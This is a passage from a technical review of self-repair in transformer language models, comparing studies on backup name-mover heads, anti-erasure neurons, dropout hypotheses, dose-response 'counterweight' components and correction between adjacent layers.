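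The selection makes these results look stronger than they are. The largest of 11,008 changes will be fairly large even if most of the changes are noise, and picking the neuron whose contribution rose most favours neurons that started out negative. In the first experiment, the tokens were also chosen for large repair. Comparing the top repairing neuron with the neuron that changed most in the other direction would be a useful control. The evidence for erasure is also weaker in Llama-7B, where only the top-ranked neuron typically had a negative direct effect before the ablation, while in the other three models the top-ranked neurons generally did.

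The neurons that do the repairing vary from token to token. Among the tokens on which L10H11 was repaired most, no neuron was in the top ten repairing neurons on more than 16 percent. That is still far above the roughly 0.3 percent expected by chance in a layer of 3,072 neurons. Rushing and Nanda noticed informally that the same neurons often repair at several positions in one text, while different texts involve different neurons. They suggest a link to suppression neurons, which other researchers had found to lower the probabilities of groups of related tokens. Such a neuron would erase only when its own group of tokens was involved.

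In all four models, roughly 60 percent of the neurons in the last MLP layer barely changed, while the other 40 percent had small changes that largely cancelled out. In Pythia-410M, the 1,000 neurons that contributed most to self-repair accounted for only about half of the layer's total change, counting both increases and decreases as positive.

This makes it hard to say how much of the repair comes from the top neurons. If five neurons contribute +0.25 and thousands of others together contribute −0.05, the layer repairs 0.20 in total, and the five neurons account for 125 percent of it. Rushing and Nanda observed that a few top neurons could often add up to most of the layer's repair, but they decided against a summary figure because small changes in the setup could alter it considerably. There is therefore no figure for anti-erasure comparable to the 30 percent for normalization.

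Ahmad and colleagues avoided part of the selection problem by using the model's weights to choose candidate neurons before measuring how any of them responded.

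## Tests of why self-repair arises

Normalization and anti-erasure describe how some of the repair happens, but not why training produces models that repair themselves. The oldest proposed explanation is dropout, a training method that switches off random units at each step so that the network can't rely on any one of them. When Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers in GPT-2 Small, they hypothesized that dropout had optimized the model to keep working when some of its parts fail.

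McGrath and colleagues then found self-repair in a Chinchilla model trained without dropout or the related methods that skip whole layers, and wrote that this disproved the hypothesis. The result shows that self-repair can arise without dropout, but dropout could still strengthen it in the models that use it. Training two otherwise identical models, one with dropout and one without, would test this.

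Without dropout, self-repair is harder to explain. A model in normal use never loses a layer, so any parameters that protect it against such a loss seem wasted. McGrath and colleagues suggested that self-repair helps during training, when a weight update might occasionally break a component and a network that can compensate for the damage will do better than one that can't. They called this "natural dropout" and stressed that it was a conjecture. They also mentioned an alternative that others had suggested, superposition, which is the idea that networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap.

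Rushing and Nanda test neither hypothesis and don't compare models trained with and without dropout. If any of their Pythia or Llama models were trained without dropout, self-repair in those models would extend McGrath and colleagues' result to single heads on ordinary text. But Rushing and Nanda's total for self-repair includes repair by the final normalization, which needs no learned robustness, so the relevant comparison would cover only repair by later heads and MLPs.

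### Iterative inference

Rushing and Nanda discuss a different idea, the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, each layer receives an estimate of the final prediction and changes it in ways that tend to reduce the remaining error. Many components would then help reduce the same error in turn, instead of each doing one fixed step in a long circuit.

For names, the hypothesis is that an early component writes a signal into the residual stream indicating that a name needs copying. The first later head that can copy names reads the signal, copies the name, and probably writes a second signal that the task is complete. Later heads that can also copy names then do not act. If a researcher ablates the first head, the task is still incomplete when the stream reaches the next head that can copy names, so that head copies the name instead, and no dedicated backup head is needed.

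For some of their evidence, Rushing and Nanda recorded a head's output, added it to the residual stream that the head reads, and ran the model again. For L21H1 in GPT-2 Medium, the head's direct effect fell. The fall grew roughly in proportion when they scaled the added output by 1, 3 and 5. They call heads that respond this way self-repressing and suggest that the output carries a "task complete" signal. Other heads are self-reinforcing: their direct effect rises. Some heads seem to combine the two behaviors.

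A head can repress itself without reading a completion signal. Because the input to each attention layer is normalized, adding a large vector can weaken everything else the head reads. A copy suppression head would probably also repress itself, since its own output would weaken the prediction it suppresses. This second case does fit the broader idea that layers reduce the error in a draft.

On a wider range of text, Rushing and Nanda saw some backup name movers copying names in the intact model, so these heads do not act only as backups. They also gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read, and the backup heads started to copy names. Both groups therefore seem to respond to the same signal, which the name movers normally remove before the backup heads can act on it. However, this transplant is equivalent to zero-ablating every head and MLP layer between the two groups,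 so it is a drastic intervention.

The account can't cover all eight backups. Two of them, L9H0 and L9H7, are in the same layer as the name movers L9H6 and L9H9, and heads in the same layer can't receive each other's output. It is also unclear what the signal is. McDougall and colleagues tested an obvious candidate, the part of the residual stream that points towards the correct name's logit, and found that it doesn't fully describe the backup effect.

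An earlier remark by Wang and colleagues suggests a simpler reason for the overlap. They thought that training was unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, but that parts could easily look redundant on a narrow task. Two heads might do different jobs across ordinary text and happen to overlap on sentences with two names.

### Heads that seem to have no backup

Rushing and Nanda also list evidence against iterative inference. They had noticed, without testing it systematically, that two common kinds of head don't seem to be repaired: previous-token heads, which copy information about the preceding token, and induction heads, which continue repeated sequences (after "A B … A" they predict "B"). Perhaps the model uses these operations so often that it dedicates particular heads to them. Other tasks may be too complex for several layers to repeat. For example, the S-inhibition heads, which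 steer the name movers away from the repeated name, belong to a circuit with several dependent steps, and a single later head can't easily redo all of them.

Gong and colleagues tested some of these types. They removed a group of heads, then held each remaining head in turn at its original output so it couldn't respond to the removal. They attributed any further loss in performance to the loss of that head's repair. They compared these losses with the ranking from conditional co-ablation, their method for finding heads that become more important after a removal. They used separate prompts for the two measurements.

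| Heads removed | Mean rank correlation between predicted and measured repair |
|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.204 |
| Induction heads | 0.193 |
| S-inhibition heads | 0.066 |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.030 |

Duplicate-token heads detect that a name has appeared before. Gong and colleagues tested each group with three prompt templates and found a positive correlation in 11 of the 12 cases. The overall mean correlation was 0.123, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.047 to 0.201.

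These correlations are weak, and they don't measure the amount of repair. A correlation of 0.193 means that the heads predicted to compensate for missing induction heads had only a slight tendency to do so. But the correlation for induction heads is almost as high as for name movers, the standard example of self-repair, which is some reason to doubt Rushing and Nanda's informal observation. Both findings could be true, because Gong and colleagues removed several heads at once and measured the effect on behaviour, including what passes through other heads. Rushing and Nanda's measure misses most of the repair when the removed head works through others. Gong and colleagues did not remove previous-token heads.

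### A by-product of ablation

Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that training had selected for self-repair. The normalization result made them doubt this. Training never prepared the model for the unnatural states that an ablation can create, so much of what looks like repair might be a side effect of mechanisms that exist for other reasons.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that the normalization explains only part of self-repair, so they do not conclude that all of it is a by-product. The by-product explanation is incomplete until someone identifies the mechanism behind the rest. Ahmad and colleagues propose that this mechanism is a fixed opposition between components that already operates in the intact model.

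### Varying the signal in steps

Ahmad and colleagues argue that ablation can't distinguish a later component that switches on when a signal disappears from one that always responds in proportion to the signal, because it compares only two states, with and without a component. They therefore varied the signal in steps.

In each of four models, they identified a core of one or two neurons that carried 53 to 57 percent of the total effect on the answer in their true-or-false task. They then set the core to values between and beyond those it has on a true statement and its false counterpart. The dose, λ, is +1 at the original value, −1 at the value from the opposite statement, and 0 at the midpoint, where the core carries no information about truth. If a core neuron has the value 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, setting it to 3.5 on the true statement is a dose of +0.5.

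At each dose they measured the contribution, E, of a later direction, which could be a neuron, an output channel of an attention head, or a fixed combination of such units. They replaced the direction's activity with what it would be for the opposite statement and recorded how far the margin between the right and wrong answers fell. This includes effects that pass through other components. Between λ = +1 and λ = −1, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

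E = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the direction contributes when the core carries no information, and γ is how strongly the direction responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call the direction a counterweight if γ is negative, meaning its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens, and a relay if γ is positive, meaning it passes the signal on.

A neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B shows how this produces apparent repair. On true statements, its own term is about −0.33 and its γ is about −0.73. In the intact model, the line gives a contribution of −1.06, which counts against the correct answer. The contribution is −0.33 at the midpoint and +0.40 with the opposite signal. The same coefficient applies in all three cases, although the change looks like repair.

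Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later directions across the four models. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. They fitted each line at three doses and used it to predict the contributions at +0.5 and −0.5, with a typical error of 9 percent of the direction's range. The models showed the same response before instruction tuning, so it seems to come from pretraining.

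The evidence is stronger for a gradual response than for a linear one. A curve through the same three points fitted the held-out doses about six times better than the line did by the study's error measure, although the curvature was small. Beyond λ = −1, the response flattens and the line no longer applies.

### How a fixed response could look noisy

Ordinary ablations do not control the dose. The table uses the core neuron from the example above, with an intact value of 4, and an invented later neuron with an own term of −0.3 and a γ of −0.7.

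| Replacement value | Dose λ | Later neuron's contribution | Apparent repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 3.5 | +0.5 | −0.65 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| 2 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4 |

With resample ablation, the same later neuron could therefore seem to repair nothing on one token and a great deal on the next. Mean ablation has a similar problem. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the dose it gives to two of the name movers in GPT-2 Small. The median dose was close to zero for both, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 in 40 percent of prompt pairs for L9H6 and 8 percent for L9H9.

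Differences in dose could explain some of the scatter that Rushing and Nanda found between tokens, but probably not all of it. A neuron's direct effect is proportional to its activity, so it changes in proportion to the dose. If dose were the only source of noise, repair would be a constant share of the actual change in direct effect. Rushing and Nanda's plots for individual tokens use the original direct effect instead, which doesn't reflect differences in dose. Redrawing them with the actual change would be a simple check. The points might still not fall on a line, because a head writes a whole vector, and the part that later components read need not change in proportion to the part that raises the correct token's logit.

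Ahmad and colleagues' claim that self-repair has a single explanation goes well beyond their main experiment, which covers one true-or-false task at one position in the text. They chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for other components. They also don't explain why models learn counterweights. Wang and colleagues speculated that heads which oppose the correct name help the model hedge, since a less confident prediction incurs a smaller loss when it is wrong.

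### Dormant backups or counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues ran a second test on the name task in GPT-2 Small, for which other researchers had already chosen the heads. They swapped the outputs of L9H6 and L9H9 between prompts with the two names exchanged, again in steps. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers responded roughly linearly, all with negative slopes. The copy suppression head L10H7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. An eighth head, L11H10, had a curved response that became nearly straight when they also controlled L10H7, which suggests that it responds largely through that head. The other two barely responded.

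Gong and colleagues also found a gradual response in the same circuit. When they reduced the name movers' output in steps of a quarter, the size of the backup heads' output rose to 1.04, 1.08, 1.11 and 1.15 times its original level, with no sudden jump at the end. They describe removing the name movers as activating dormant backups, but their results count against a backup that stays off until the main heads fail completely.

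A negative slope means only that a head contributes more as the signal weakens. A backup that gradually took over would also have a negative slope, so the slope doesn't show that the backups are merely ceasing to oppose the name movers. A head's behaviour in the intact model distinguishes the two explanations. L10H7 works against the correct name there, so its response to the ablation is to oppose that name less. The backup heads together already push towards the correct name in the intact model and push harder after the ablation, so "backup" seems the better description for them, even if they are never fully dormant.

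The two studies also disagree about head L10H6. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup because its direct contribution to the margin between the names rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when they remove the name movers. In Ahmad and colleagues' main analysis, its slope is indistinguishable from zero. Gong and colleagues deleted three heads and measured a direct contribution, whereas Ahmad and colleagues swapped two and measured the total effect. With another choice of reference values, Ahmad and colleagues found reliable slopes for all ten heads, so the result for weakly responding heads depends on the method.

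### Adjacent layers that correct each other

If later components oppose earlier ones in the intact model, this should be visible without ablating anything. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, used about 100,000 tokens of text to compare the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for opposite vectors. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), adjacent layers typically scored between −0.15 and −0.3, meaning that each layer partly reversed what the previous one had just added. Layers further apart were mostly unrelated or reinforced each other.

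The models learn this reversal during pretraining. In OLMo 7B, Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent reversal after 5 percent of training, but it had begun by 21 percent and strengthened from there. They also scaled a layer's output, for example by doubling it, before the next layer read it. The next layer's opposition rose and fell almost linearly with the size of that output. When they removed the output entirely, the next layer sometimes wrote in the direction of the missing output, as in self-repair. They caution that such extreme settings don't occur in normal use and that this compensation may have a separate cause.

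The correction is selective. In Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer almost completely cancelled some parts of the previous layer's output and amplified others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context, though they did not test this.

GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show the pattern. Patrawala and colleagues tentatively link this to dropout, which both designs include. Phi-3 is an interesting comparison because its design is based on Llama 2 with dropout added. If dropout does prevent correction between adjacent layers, its effect is the opposite of what Wang and colleagues proposed, which was that dropout encourages backup heads. But GPT-2 repairs itself without the pattern, so self-repair doesn't require this kind of correction, and the missing pattern is weak evidence about Wang and colleagues'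 proposal. Two model families are also too few to separate the effect of dropout from other differences between models.

The results fit iterative inference in that layers revise the output of earlier layers during normal operation. However, Patrawala and colleagues measured whether layers oppose each other, and a layer can reverse the previous layer's change without bringing the prediction closer to the right token. The correction also comes almost entirely from the next layer, whereas under iterative inference any capable later layer could continue an unfinished computation. The Gemma counterweight described above, for instance, is ten layers after one of the core neurons and five after the other. Correction between adjacent layers is also strongest in the first two-thirds of a model, while Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair mostly in the later layers.
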